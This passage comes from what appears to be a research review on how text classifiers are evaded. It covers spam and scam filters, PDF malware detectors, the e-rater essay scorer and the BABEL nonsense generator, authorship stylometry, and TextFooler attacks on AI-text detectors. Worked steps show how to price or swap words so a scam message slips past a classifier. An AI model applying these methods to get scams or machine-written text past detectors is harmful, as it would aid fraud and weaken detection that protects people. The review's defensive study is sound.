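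Allagan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on evasion cost. Let *c* be the lowest cost of any possible edit. If at least a share α of the sites that a classifier catches could get past it with one such edit, then at least a share α of those sites have a minimal evasion cost of *c* or less. If α is at least a half, their median cost is also *c* or less.

This follows from the definition of a site's minimal evasion cost, which is the lowest cost of any set of edits that works. It therefore can't exceed the cost of any particular set that works. For every site in the share α, a single edit of cost *c* works, so the site's minimal evasion cost is at most *c*. If these sites make up at least half of those caught, the middle site in order of minimal evasion cost also has a cost of at most *c*.

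The same holds for any other classifier that has at least a share α of such sites. Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the price of features, not the complexity of the model. This goes further than the proposition, because α depends on the classifier and could be small for one that gives low-priced features little weight. With all 30 features, only 31% of sites could evade at a price of 1, so the proposition allowed a median above 1. The experiments found a median of 2 for all four classifiers, which the proposition doesn't imply. With the seven surface features, the share was 62%, so the median had to be 1.

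These are features of websites, so applying the result to prose is an inference. The proof would apply to any set of edits with assigned costs, including edits to text given to an embedding classifier. But only experiments on text can show how many messages would get past a classifier after one low-cost edit.

### Pricing the edits to a scam message

The scam classifier from the first section shows how one easily changed feature can determine the minimum effort needed to evade detection. Its score was −2.0 − 0.1 × (words per sentence) + 1.5 × (asks for money) + 2.0 × (contains a threat). It flags any message that scores above 0, and the original message scored 0.7. The effort figures below are invented.

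| Edit | New message | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the sentences | "We locked your account, and unless you send $50 in gift cards today we will delete your files." | 1 | −0.3 |
| Drop the threat | "We locked your account. Send $50 in gift cards today to unlock it." | 6 | −1.15 |
| Drop the request | "We locked your account. We will delete your files today." | Infinite | −0.5 |

All three versions get past the classifier. Dropping the threat has a high cost because fewer people will pay, and dropping the request defeats the purpose of the message. Joining the sentences has a cost of 1, which is the minimal evasion cost. This minimum would stay at 1 if dropping the threat had a cost of 60, because the sender would still join the sentences.

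The operator could replace the sentence-length measurement with a constant of −2.8, which keeps the original message's score at 0.7. Joining the sentences would then no longer change the score. The easiest remaining way to evade the classifier would be to drop the threat, so the minimal evasion cost would rise from 1 to 6.

But sentence length also helped the original classifier avoid flagging innocent senders. For example, an electricity company might send this reminder: "Our records show that you have not paid your March bill, so please pay $50 by Friday or we will have to disconnect your supply." It asks for money and contains a threat, but it is a single sentence of 25 words. The original classifier gives it −1.0 and lets it through, while the new one gives it 0.7 and flags it.

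A compromise is to keep sentence length but cut its weight to 0.02, with a constant of −2.64. The joined message then scores 0.5, so the classifier still flags it, and the sender would need a sentence of at least 43 words to get through. A cheap feature sets the floor only if it has enough influence to change the decision. (The compromise doesn't help the electricity company, whose reminder now scores 0.36.)

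Joining the sentences has the same drawbacks for the sender if the classifier uses an embedding, but the operator can't tell from a list of features whether that edit will be enough to evade the classifier.

### Adding innocent words

Early on, spammers found an easy way to evade filters that score individual words. They could add words typical of legitimate email, which lower a message's spam score, and leave the sales pitch alone. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words it takes to get half of the blocked spam past filters trained on the Hotmail messages described earlier.

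| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words | Maximum entropy: words | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common words on Usenet, an early discussion network | 898 | 845 | None |
| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found by testing the filter | 59 | 20 | 3,000–4,300 |
| Best words found by testing the filter | 29 | 9 | 62,000–69,000 |

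Random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer. So many spammers had already tried them that they had become a sign of spam.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate, but it was easier to evade once the spammer could test words, because it gave some words very large weights. The attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to nearly 100%. Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective, and retraining on attacked messages brought both filters back to about their original level.

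Adding unrelated words isn't paraphrase, but these attacks show that the difficulty of changing a feature depends on whether the attacker adds or removes a word. It is hard to take the word "Viagra" out of an advertisement for Viagra without losing the message, but very easy to add an innocent word.

A defender can respond by training a filter in which words can count towards spam but never against it. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) tested such filters in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker who knew everything about the ordinary filters got every spam message through by adding seven words in one collection of emails and four in another. Adding words could not help spam evade the restricted filters. However, the restriction reduced accuracy on unaltered email from 96.5% to 82.6% in the first collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% in the second.

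*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) split each email into segments so that innocent words in one segment couldn't dilute the spam in another. In Fleshman and colleagues' comparison, under attack, this method caught 74% of the spam in the first collection, while the restricted filter caught 82%.

A newer design may avoid most of the loss of accuracy. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a detector for Android malware that turns each named feature of an app into an embedding. For each position in the embeddings, the detector keeps only the highest value among the app's features, and it combines these values so that a higher one never lowers the malware score. Adding features therefore can't make an app look safer. None of the five kinds of attack they tried evaded the detector, and it performed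 as well as the best existing detectors on unaltered apps.

All these defences deal with additions. They force a spammer to remove or reword the suspicious parts, which is what a paraphrase does anyway.

### Swapping one word for another

Rewording barely changes a message when another word has the same meaning. In 2007, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, proposed replacing words in spam with synonyms. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), showed that the usual cost formula overstates the cost of such swaps. If a filter has one feature for "money" and another for "cash", replacing one word with the other changes both features, so the formula counts two changes even though the message reads almost the same. Li and Vorobeychik adjusted the formula so that a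 swap between equivalent features adds no cost.

They then simulated attacks on email filters that used between 5 and 1,000 words. A filter typically reached its lowest error with fairly few words when there were no attackers, but it needed more when there were. If a filter counts "money" but not "cash", a spammer can swap one for the other without changing the message, and the fewer words the filter counts, the more such swaps are available.

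This is a problem for named features because people find short lists easiest to understand. The problem is with short lists of words, though, and names can also help solve it. Li and Vorobeychik suggest merging equivalent words into one feature, such as "contains 'money', 'cash' or a similar word". Merging often worked much better than specialised defences on one collection of emails, but relatively poorly on another. A question such as "does this ask for money?" merges every way of asking into one feature, because the correct answer is the same however the request is worded.

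Embeddings also merge words, since synonyms tend to get similar numbers. Word-swapping programs have succeeded against BERT, which suggests that this gives only partial protection against rewording.

Language models have since made it cheap to reword a whole message. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword old spam that SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had caught. Each email cost 0.17 cents to reword. When the emails had only minimal headers (the technical information about sender and route), 73.7% of the reworded ones got through, compared with 9.4% when they had their original headers. Replacing individual suspicious words from a list got at most 0.4% through in either case.

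The headers seem to have acted as features that are hard to change, because rewording the body does not alter them. However, the two percentages come from different sets of emails, and the first is based on only 137 messages. SpamAssassin had missed 91% of the spam with minimal headers before any rewording, so that test included only the few emails it could still detect from their text.

### Features the attacker has to keep

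If features that are easy to change make a classifier easy to evade, an operator could use only features that are hard to change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) lists this as one of two routes to a robust detector. The other is the approach of Fleshman and colleagues, in which the attacker can only increase feature values and an increase never lowers the score.

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested the first route on detectors of malicious PDF files. They call a feature *conserved* if changing it by itself would stop the malicious code from working. They found eight conserved features in a detector with about 6,000 features.

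Tong and colleagues' main attack was a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF, guided by the detector's score, and checks that the file still does harm. The original detector withstood the attack on only 16 of 100 malicious files. A detector that used only the eight conserved features withstood it on all 100. But on ordinary files, that detector missed 11% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones, which they call impractical.

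A standard statistical method for picking the eight most useful features chose only three of the conserved features, which an attacker needs, and the resulting detector was easy to evade. The features that best separate malicious from harmless files are often due to an attacker's laziness, such as leaving out the author's name, and are easy for the attacker to fix. Conserved features may be common in harmless files too.

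Text classifiers probably have the same conflict. Tong and colleagues suggest that links and attachments might be the conserved features of spam, but much legitimate email has them too. Invoices and scams both contain requests for payment. The conflict is worse in detecting AI authorship, because human and AI writing can contain the same points.

Tong and colleagues got better results by keeping all the features and retraining the detector on simulated attacks that left the conserved features unchanged. This raised the share of files that withstood the main attack from 16% to 87%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary files. Retraining on simulated attacks that could change any feature reached only 62%. Knowing which features are hard for an attacker to change can therefore help a defender even when those features are too weak to use by themselves, but it is hard to tell which ones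 they are without knowing what each feature measures.

### When the measurement fails

A feature that is hard to change may be easy to hide. Tong and colleagues wrote important PDF tags in an alternative notation that PDF readers can interpret but one detector's feature-extraction program could not. A version of that detector that used only conserved features then caught none of the malicious files, although the files still contained all of those features. The version they had retrained with all the features withstood the attack for 98% of files.

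The same objection applies to message properties, because rewording a request for money may change whether a program detects it. The attacker can then keep the request, however valuable it is, just by rewording it. Programs that extract events from text also fail on some paraphrases, as the section on whole-text paraphrase describes.

Language models vary widely in accuracy at this kind of measurement, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had five models identify the action each of 99 emails requested: following a link, opening an attachment, replying, or none that could be determined. Each model classified every email five times, and two experts supplied the correct answers. The models got between 62% (a small Qwen model) and 98% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the emails right all five times. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based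 Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025) also reports mixed results across models.

Toth and colleagues had a language model write six new versions of each of 3,300 emails, keeping the intent but varying the length and the organisations mentioned. Two larger models classified the originals and the new versions as phishing, spam or legitimate. Qwen-2.5-72B was less accurate on the new versions, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was equally accurate or up to two percentage points more accurate. These models judged the whole email and didn't report individual features, and the new versions weren't designed to fool them. The results suggest that how much rewording misleads a model depends heavily on the model.

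## Experiments with human writers

People can plan a whole text around what they think a classifier measures, which a program that swaps single words can't do. Researchers have run experiments with writers who knew a classifier's features and with writers who didn't, but none of the main experiments compared the two groups on the same task.

Most of the writers also composed new texts instead of rewording old ones. Their results are good evidence of how well people can deliberately control named features, but weaker evidence of how much of a message's meaning they preserve when they do.

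### Writers who knew how the scorer worked

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for admission to graduate school, has used a program called e-rater to grade essays since 1999. An essay scorer is a text classifier whose categories are grades, from 1 to 6 on the GRE scale. An attacker wants a higher grade than the essay deserves.

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues looked for weaknesses in e-rater by inviting people to trick it. The writers received a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE questions, they had to write one essay that e-rater would grade too high and one that it would grade too low, and explain their reasoning. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might grade essays inaccurately if a high-stakes test relied on it alone.

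Twenty-seven people took part, including students, linguistics professors and ETS writing assessment specialists. They produced 63 essays and made predictions about 54 of them. Two trained readers graded every essay without knowing what its writer intended. A prediction was correct if e-rater's grade differed from the readers' average in the direction the writer predicted.

| Prediction | Essays | Correct | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1–1.5 | Gap of 2–3 | Gap of 3 or more |
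|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-rater will grade too high | 30 | 26 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| e-rater will grade too low | 24 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The writers had the same description for both tasks but succeeded about twice as often at getting a grade that was too high as at getting one that was too low. This is probably because they could raise a grade by adding things that e-rater counts. To get a grade that was too low, they had to write an essay that readers would admire without the features that most good essays have, and knowing what to change helps less when the change makes the text worse.

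The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times. It worked about as well to repeat one paragraph with a reworded opening, a few new key words and the other sentences reordered. Other successful essays rambled, missed the point or argued badly, but used complex sentences and words that suited the topic.

E-rater's record on ordinary essays gives a rough comparison, since the experiment had no control group of writers who knew nothing about e-rater. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (2000), by the same researchers, reports that e-rater came within one point of a human reader on 93% of ordinary GRE essays. It did so on about 65% of the essays that people wrote to trick it. Agreement between the two human readers fell much less, from 99% to 92%.

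The writers made e-rater less accurate, but their knowledge of its features may explain only part of the drop. The earlier study found that e-rater gave fewer very high and very low grades than people did. A deliberately bad essay would therefore tend to get too high a grade even if its writer knew nothing about the program. Someone could also think of repeating a paragraph without reading a description of e-rater.

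In response, ETS added checks to later versions of e-rater that flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them straight to human readers, as Powers and colleagues noted in a 2014 summary. Other checks detect essays that share very few words with the question. ETS began using e-rater alongside human readers for live GRE essays in 2008.

### Published features and a nonsense generator

The first version of e-rater used more than 60 features. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a replacement that uses far fewer. The new version measures errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style; the essay's organisation and development; and the length and rarity of its words. Two more features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of graded essays on the same question. Attali and Burstein contrasted this with a rival program, IntelliMetric, which used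 hundreds of undisclosed features.

The researchers disclosed how the features were calculated as well as their names. For example, the organisation feature compares an essay with a five-paragraph model that has an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion. A fourth main point adds nothing to the score.

For each type of error, e-rater adds 1 to the number of errors, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it also gives an error-free essay of 1,000 words a lower error rate (1/1,000 before the logarithm) than an error-free essay of 200 words (1/200). Attali and Burstein had tried to make the features relatively independent of length, but anyone who reads the formula can see that length still helps here.

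In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020), a critic of automated scoring, describes a program he built with three undergraduates in 2014. It turns one to three keywords into a nonsense essay with long, rare words. They based its design largely on the published description of e-rater's features, and it took them four weeks of weekly meetings. One essay that received the top grade contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

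Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to an ETS website that sold practice GRE tests graded by e-rater. All of them received at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. Fourteen of those 16 essays were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman had made the longer essays by mixing paragraphs from two essays on the same keywords.

The generator shows that someone who knows a scorer's features can design a text to score well with no regard for its meaning. It is less clear that knowing the features' names was necessary. The generator was designed around one scorer's features, but its essays also received high grades from three others, including a classroom version of IntelliMetric, whose features were secret. Presumably IntelliMetric rewarded similar things. Perelman's team could also see the grades of the essays they submitted, so the names weren't their only source of information.

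The essays had no message to preserve, which makes the task much easier than paraphrase. In a 2014 ETS experiment that came closer to rewording, Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a student might do after memorising a list. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that 80% to 90% of the essays kept the same grade.

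Knowing a feature and having an obvious way to change it usually made no difference in this case. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The experiment does not show how much a student could gain by writing the whole essay in this style.

### How ETS detected the nonsense

Cahill and Flor worked at ETS, and Chodorow had helped run the 2001 experiment. They used Perelman's generator to produce 106,239 essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version, which had new features for grammar, coherence and use of sources, gave many of them lower grades, but still much higher than the essays deserved.

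Cahill and colleagues then trained a second classifier to distinguish generated essays from real ones, using the features e-rater uses for grading. The new classifier made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays.

The same features could support both a poor grader and a perfect detector because the two classifiers combined them differently. E-rater calculates a grade by adding up weighted features, as the scam classifier in the first section does. Rare words raise the grade, and the formula can't treat an extreme number of them as suspicious. The generator used so many that its vocabulary values didn't overlap with those of real essays. The detector combined many decision trees, which can learn that a value is too high. Some of e-rater's weakness came from its linear formula, as with the PDF detectors described earlier.

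Cahill and colleagues also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams. It flagged fewer than 100, and human readers had given nearly all of those a score of 1 or judged them impossible to grade. In a high-stakes exam, a flagged essay would go to a human reader.

Perelman replies that the detector is unnecessary because no student can run the generator during an exam. Students can memorise long words and pad their essays, and Perelman expects the detector to miss such essays. Cahill and colleagues agree that a student is unlikely to produce text like the generator's, and that essays with only some nonsense may be harder to detect. An attacker who keeps each feature within its normal range would also avoid the extreme values that the detector used to identify the generator's essays, though the grade would probably rise less.

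Some indirect evidence concerns coached students. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater graded GRE essays by test-takers from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be one reason, because e-rater would reward long memorised passages that a person would recognise as partly off topic. They had not tested whether the schools taught students about e-rater's features.

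### Software that suggests the edits

Other experiments concern *authorship attribution*, in which a classifier compares an anonymous text with writing samples from several candidates and picks the most likely author. Whistleblowers and anonymous bloggers have reason to evade such classifiers. The features usually measure style, such as how often someone uses "upon" or how long their sentences are.

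*Use Fewer Instances of the Letter "i"* (McDonald, Afroz and colleagues, 2012) presented Anonymouth, a program that shows writers which features of a document to change and how. Its users therefore knew the direction in which to change each feature as well as its name. In a user study, 80% of participants hid their authorship from a classifier that used a limited set of features.

The disguise failed against classifiers that used larger sets of features. A writer who follows the program's suggestions changes the habits it measures but may keep others, and a classifier that measures those other habits can still recognise the writer. McDonald and colleagues also found that people struggled to modify documents they had already written. This suggests that studies in which people write from scratch may make evasion look easier than it is for someone revising a finished text.

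### Disguise without guidance

People can disguise their style without suggestions, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much the suggestions helped. For *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) recruited writers online and used the work of the 45 who followed all the instructions. Each supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier formal writing. They then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood while trying to hide their identity, without advice on how to do it. They also described their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading a 2,500-word sample. The whole task took about an hour.

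Brennan and colleagues tested three classifiers, all with named features:

- A small neural network used nine measures, such as average sentence length, syllables per word and readability.
- A vocabulary-based method looked for words that an author had chosen over many possible synonyms.
- A *support vector machine*, which looks for the boundary that best separates the authors, used 557 features. Most of these were the frequencies of 403 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the rest included letters, punctuation and parts of speech.

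The researchers repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 candidates at random from the 45 authors. On undisguised writing, all three classifiers did far better than chance. The one with nine features identified between 25% and 63% of authors, depending on the number of candidates. On the passages in which people tried to hide their identity, accuracy fell to about chance, and only the classifier with 557 features stayed above it. That classifier was also about half as likely as the others to mistake an imitation for McCarthy's own writing.

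Many participants said afterwards that they had "dumbed down" their writing with shorter sentences and less descriptive words. Brennan and colleagues found that the passages had changed most in features such as sentence length, word length, syllables per word and readability. Most of these were among the nine features used by the smallest classifier. Participants changed them without being told what the features were, because most people associate style with sentence length and difficult words.

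A published list of features as obvious as these may not help attackers much, since they might try changing them anyway. A list could help more with features that few people would guess, such as how often a writer uses particular pairs of letters, but writers may also find those features harder to control.

### Adding a control group

Brennan and colleagues compared the disguised passages, which described a neighbourhood, with the participants' earlier writing. A person's earlier texts often cover similar subjects, which helps a classifier match them to each other. The neighbourhood was a new subject, so the classifier would probably have done worse on these passages even if the writers had not tried to disguise their style.

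In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) first reanalysed the texts from the original experiment and got similar results. They then used data from 65 new participants, who all described their neighbourhood and were randomly assigned to write normally, hide their style or imitate McCarthy.

They also used a computer to translate the normal descriptions into another language and back. This test is the closest to plain paraphrasing because it starts from a finished text and mostly keeps its meaning. The table gives the accuracy of a support vector machine with 552 features, a close reconstruction of the original set.

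| Text | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 48.9% | 36.6% | 32.3% |
| Translated into Japanese and back | 34.8% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 34.5% | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| Hiding their style | 29.4% | 14.0% | 7.4% |
| Chance | 20.0% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

Disguising their style did make writers harder to identify, but the original study had overstated the effect. In that study, the classifier correctly attributed about 82% of earlier writing samples when choosing among 40 candidates. In the new experiment, it identified only 30.2% of people who wrote normally on the set subject, though it had only 20 candidates to choose from. The two figures come from different people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the drop in accuracy in the original study came from the change in subject and setting.

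The change of subject may also explain an odd result from 2012. Translating passages into Japanese and back with Google's software did not change the vocabulary-based method's accuracy of about 85%, although people had reduced it to about chance by disguising their writing. Unlike the disguised passages, which were about something new, the translated ones kept their subject and probably much of its vocabulary.

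The replication also limits how much feature names could have helped these writers. With ten candidates, people who hid their style without guidance brought accuracy down to 14.0%, and chance was 10%. A list of all 552 features could have lowered it by only about four more points before it reached chance. Names might matter more for people who have to keep most of an existing text, as the users of Anonymouth tried to do. (The program itself is now nearly impossible to run on current computers, according to Wang and colleagues.)

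None of these studies measured how much of the intended message was lost when writers disguised their style. Participants could choose what to say about their neighbourhood, so someone avoiding complicated sentences could also leave out complicated thoughts. Wang and colleagues did examine the translations, and most sentences kept their meaning. But one translation left out a grocery store five minutes from a woman's house and said that she "came from her house 5 minutes from her house".

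### How the number of features matters

Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006), in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, estimated how many changes to a text it takes to hide its author from a classifier whose features are known. They used the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in the 1780s. Scholars long disputed whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of the essays, but now generally credit Madison. Kacmarcik and Gamon imagined that Madison wanted a classifier to attribute those twelve to Hamilton.

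"Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity" (Kacmarcik and Gamon, 2006) examined how many word changes it would take for classifiers to attribute the twelve disputed Federalist Papers to Hamilton instead of Madison. Kacmarcik and Gamon used decision trees to find the words that best separated the two men's writing and to calculate how often each word should appear. When they chose words only by how well they separated the two, a classifier still attributed half of the papers to Madison after every word on the list had been adjusted. They had more success when they considered only words that at least one of the men used often. Adjusting 14 of these words, which took an average of 14.2 changes per 1,000 words of text, was enough to make five classifiers attribute all twelve papers to Hamilton.

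Kacmarcik and Gamon changed the word counts they gave to the classifiers and didn't rewrite the papers. For example, paper 49 has 3,849 words and needed 42 changes, including six more uses of "upon", nine fewer of "on", seven more of "to" and six more of "in". Madison could have replaced "on" with "upon" six times, which would count as 12 of the 42 changes. But adding "to" seven times would mean rephrasing sentences, which would alter other counts too. The figure of 14.2 therefore measures how much the word counts had to change, and the amount of editing could be higher or lower.

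The five classifiers used different numbers of words as features. The table shows how much the same 14 adjustments reduced each classifier's confidence that Madison was the author.

| Words the classifier used | Average reduction in confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.0% |
| 8 | 93.5% |
| 11 | 82.7% |
| 30 | 84.4% |
| 70 | 74.7% |

Kacmarcik and Gamon concluded that classifiers with very few features are brittle. This result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the attack did not adjust many of the words used by a 70-word classifier. An attacker who knew all 70 could adjust more of them, but would have to make more changes to the text. Adjusting seven words took 9.9 changes per 1,000 words of text, and adjusting 35 took 25.1.

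They also tried *unmasking*, a method that Koppel and Schler introduced in 2004. It trains a classifier to distinguish two sets of texts, removes the features the classifier relies on most, and repeats this several times. If the same person wrote both sets, accuracy drops quickly, because only a few superficial habits separated them. Unmasking still linked the altered papers to Madison after 14 adjustments, though less clearly than before, and further adjustments weakened the link. A defender who uses only named features can therefore still identify writers who change only the most obvious ones.

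Larger feature sets withstood disguise better in both the experiments with Anonymouth and those with the 45 writers. But in the study by Brennan and colleagues, the three classifiers also used different methods, so the number of features may not be the only reason for the difference.

A large feature set doesn't guarantee protection either. In the replication, the classifier with 552 features identified only 4.3% of people who hid their style when there were 20 candidates, slightly less than the 5% expected by chance. Each added feature makes more work for someone who adjusts word counts one at a time, but writing in a different manner changes many features at once, because shorter sentences and simpler words also affect punctuation, function words and letter frequencies.

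### The missing comparison with embeddings

Nearly all the classifiers in these experiments used named features. Their failures show that people can evade such classifiers, but embedding classifiers might have failed just as often on the same texts.

Wang and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They trained only its final layer, so the classifier used an embedding that training did not change. For every number of candidates they compared, it identified people who wrote normally at least as often as people who disguised their style or people whose texts were translated. Disguise therefore seems to reduce the accuracy of embedding classifiers too.

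The test can't show which kind of classifier is easier to evade. Wang and colleagues described it as exploratory, ran it on only ten random candidate sets of each size instead of 1,000, and did no statistical tests. A fair comparison would also need classifiers that were equally accurate on the control group, because a classifier that seldom identifies people who write normally has little accuracy to lose.

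In the essay experiments, Cahill and colleagues used word embeddings to measure how closely related the words in each essay were on average, since the words in nonsense have little to do with each other. On its own, this measurement separated generated essays from real ones well for four of the five exam tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably for the fifth. The named vocabulary feature separated them completely for all five, because the generator used far more rare words than any student would. This feature wouldn't detect a paraphrase that kept to ordinary vocabulary.

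## Automatic word substitution against both kinds of classifier

A program can attack a classifier with named features and an embedding classifier in the same way, whereas the experiments with human writers didn't use the same attack on both. These programs usually replace words with synonyms. Studies that tried this on both kinds of classifier have had conflicting results about which is easier to evade. Much of the difference seems to come from whether the program searched for swaps that worked against each classifier or chose them without using the classifier.

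### How a substitution attack works

TextFooler, the word-swapping program of Jin and colleagues, needs score access. Suppose an embedding classifier gives a confidence of 0.67 to the scam message "We locked your account. Send $50 in gift cards today or we will delete your files." With invented confidences, the attack might go like this:

1. **Rank the words.** Removing "delete" lowers the confidence to 0.55, removing "locked" lowers it to 0.60, and the other words matter less. The program leaves function words such as "the" alone, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.
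2. **Propose synonyms.** For "delete", the program looks up words with similar embeddings, such as "erase" and "remove". It discards any that are a different part of speech or that change the embedding of the whole text too much.
3. **Keep what works.** "Erase" gives a confidence of 0.58 and "remove" gives 0.54, so the program keeps "remove" and moves on to "locked". "Blocked" brings the confidence down to 0.48, which is below the threshold, and the program stops.

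The message now reads "We blocked your account. Send $50 in gift cards today or we will remove your files." If several synonyms had got the message past the classifier, TextFooler would have chosen the one that kept it closest to the original.

The same attack fails against the scam classifier with three named features. Replacing "delete" with "remove" leaves the sentence length, the request and the threat unchanged, so the score stays at 0.7 unless the new word causes an error in the program that detects threats. The ranking doesn't help either, because deleting a word shortens the average sentence from 8 words to 7.5, which raises the score by 0.05. Joining the two sentences would still get the message past the classifier, but TextFooler never joins sentences.

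### Ten statistics against 1,024 numbers

The most direct comparison is by Crothers, Japkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Neural-Statistical Features in Detection of Generative Transformers*. They trained the same type of classifier, a linear support vector machine, on different sets of features to detect text written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

One classifier used ten named statistics, including two readability scores, several measures of how closely the word frequencies follow the pattern typical of human writing, and the frequency of idioms, clichés and archaic phrases. The readability scores received the largest weights. Another classifier used an embedding of 1,024 numbers from RoBERTa, which the researchers had not fine-tuned for detection. A third used both the statistics and the embedding. All three were linear, so linearity can't explain the differences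 between them, although it might explain the differences in the PDF experiments.

Crothers and colleagues then attacked 200 texts, some written by people and some by GPT-2. They used TextFooler and DeepWordBug, a program that misspells important words (turning "million" into "mililon", for example). Both programs had score access, and the researchers used them to make GPT-2's texts look human and human texts look machine-written.

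| Features | Accuracy before attack | Synonyms: success rate | Synonyms: accuracy after | Misspellings: success rate | Misspellings: accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 named statistics | 70.5% | 15.6% | 59.5% | 3.5% | 68.0% |
| 1,024-number embedding | 78.0% | 96.2% | 3.0% | 61.5% | 30.0% |
| Both | 81.0% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 8.0% | 74.5% |

TextFooler changed the classification of 150 of the 156 texts that the embedding classifier had got right, but only 22 of the 141 that the named-statistics classifier had got right. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

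The combined classifier was the most accurate on unaltered texts. It did about as well as the named features alone under the synonym attack, and better under the misspelling attack. An operator who already had an embedding classifier would therefore have gained a lot by adding ten named features.

Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, got a similar benefit from different features. Their program converts a text to a standard form and measures how much the text changes, for instance by counting edited characters and comparing vocabularies. A neural network receives both the text and these measurements. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the network caught 82.6% of AI-written texts under attacks that rewrite the wording, compared with 48.8% for a network whose only defence was training on attacked examples. The added features measure signs of tampering,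 so they don't help against someone who composes a fresh text.

In Crothers and colleagues' experiment, successful attacks on the named statistics also damaged the text more. The researchers measured this with MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing. After successful synonym attacks, the score fell by 0.095 for the named statistics, 0.036 for the combined classifier and 0.012 for the embedding. A program that has to make more swaps will probably use worse synonyms. But the first figure is based on at most 22 texts, and MAUVE doesn't measure whether the meaning survived. In one of their examples, the program replaced "Mississippi" with "Biloxi", a city in that state, which changed the meaning of the sentence even though it still reads well.

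### Why the statistics were hard to move

One word makes little difference to an average over a whole text. The Flesch index, one of the two readability scores, is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

In a text of 400 words and 20 sentences, replacing a two-syllable word with a three-syllable one adds 1/400 = 0.0025 to the average number of syllables per word. This lowers the readability index by about 0.2 points on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 100. Twenty such swaps lower it by 4.2 points. It is also hard to identify which words to change with TextFooler, because deleting any one of them has a similarly tiny effect.

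Joining five pairs of sentences would lower the index by 6.8 points, because the average sentence would grow from 20 words to 26.7. But TextFooler cannot join sentences, because it only swaps words. Jin and colleagues developed and tested it on neural networks, where single words can matter a great deal.

The experiment shows that named statistics resist an attack designed for neural networks. It doesn't show how they would fare against an attacker who knew that readability mattered and edited the sentences accordingly. The second section's claim that names add little once an attacker has unlimited access to scores assumes that the attacker tries the right kinds of edit. An attacker could learn which kinds to try from a list of features.

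In a parallel from image recognition, *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) tested networks that first identify named concepts in a picture and then use those concepts to classify it. These networks withstood attacks on their unnamed internal numbers better than ordinary networks did, but were weaker against attacks aimed at the concepts.

The comparison by Crothers and colleagues has other limits:

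- The embedding classifier was more accurate before the attack, so the two attacks started from different sets of correctly classified texts. On output from a larger version of GPT-2 the classifiers were almost equally accurate (71.2% for the statistics and 71.5% for the embedding), but the researchers attacked only texts from the smaller version.
- The success rates combine both directions. They don't show how often GPT-2's texts evaded detection, or what happened to the false positive rate.
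- GPT-2 is long out of date. Even in 2022, neither classifier did much better than guessing on text from its successor, GPT-3 (58.5% and 56.6%).

### Swaps made without consulting the classifier

TextFooler searches for word swaps that fool the classifier it targets. In a 2026 experiment that swapped synonyms without such a search, performance fell more for classifiers using named measurements than for those using embeddings.

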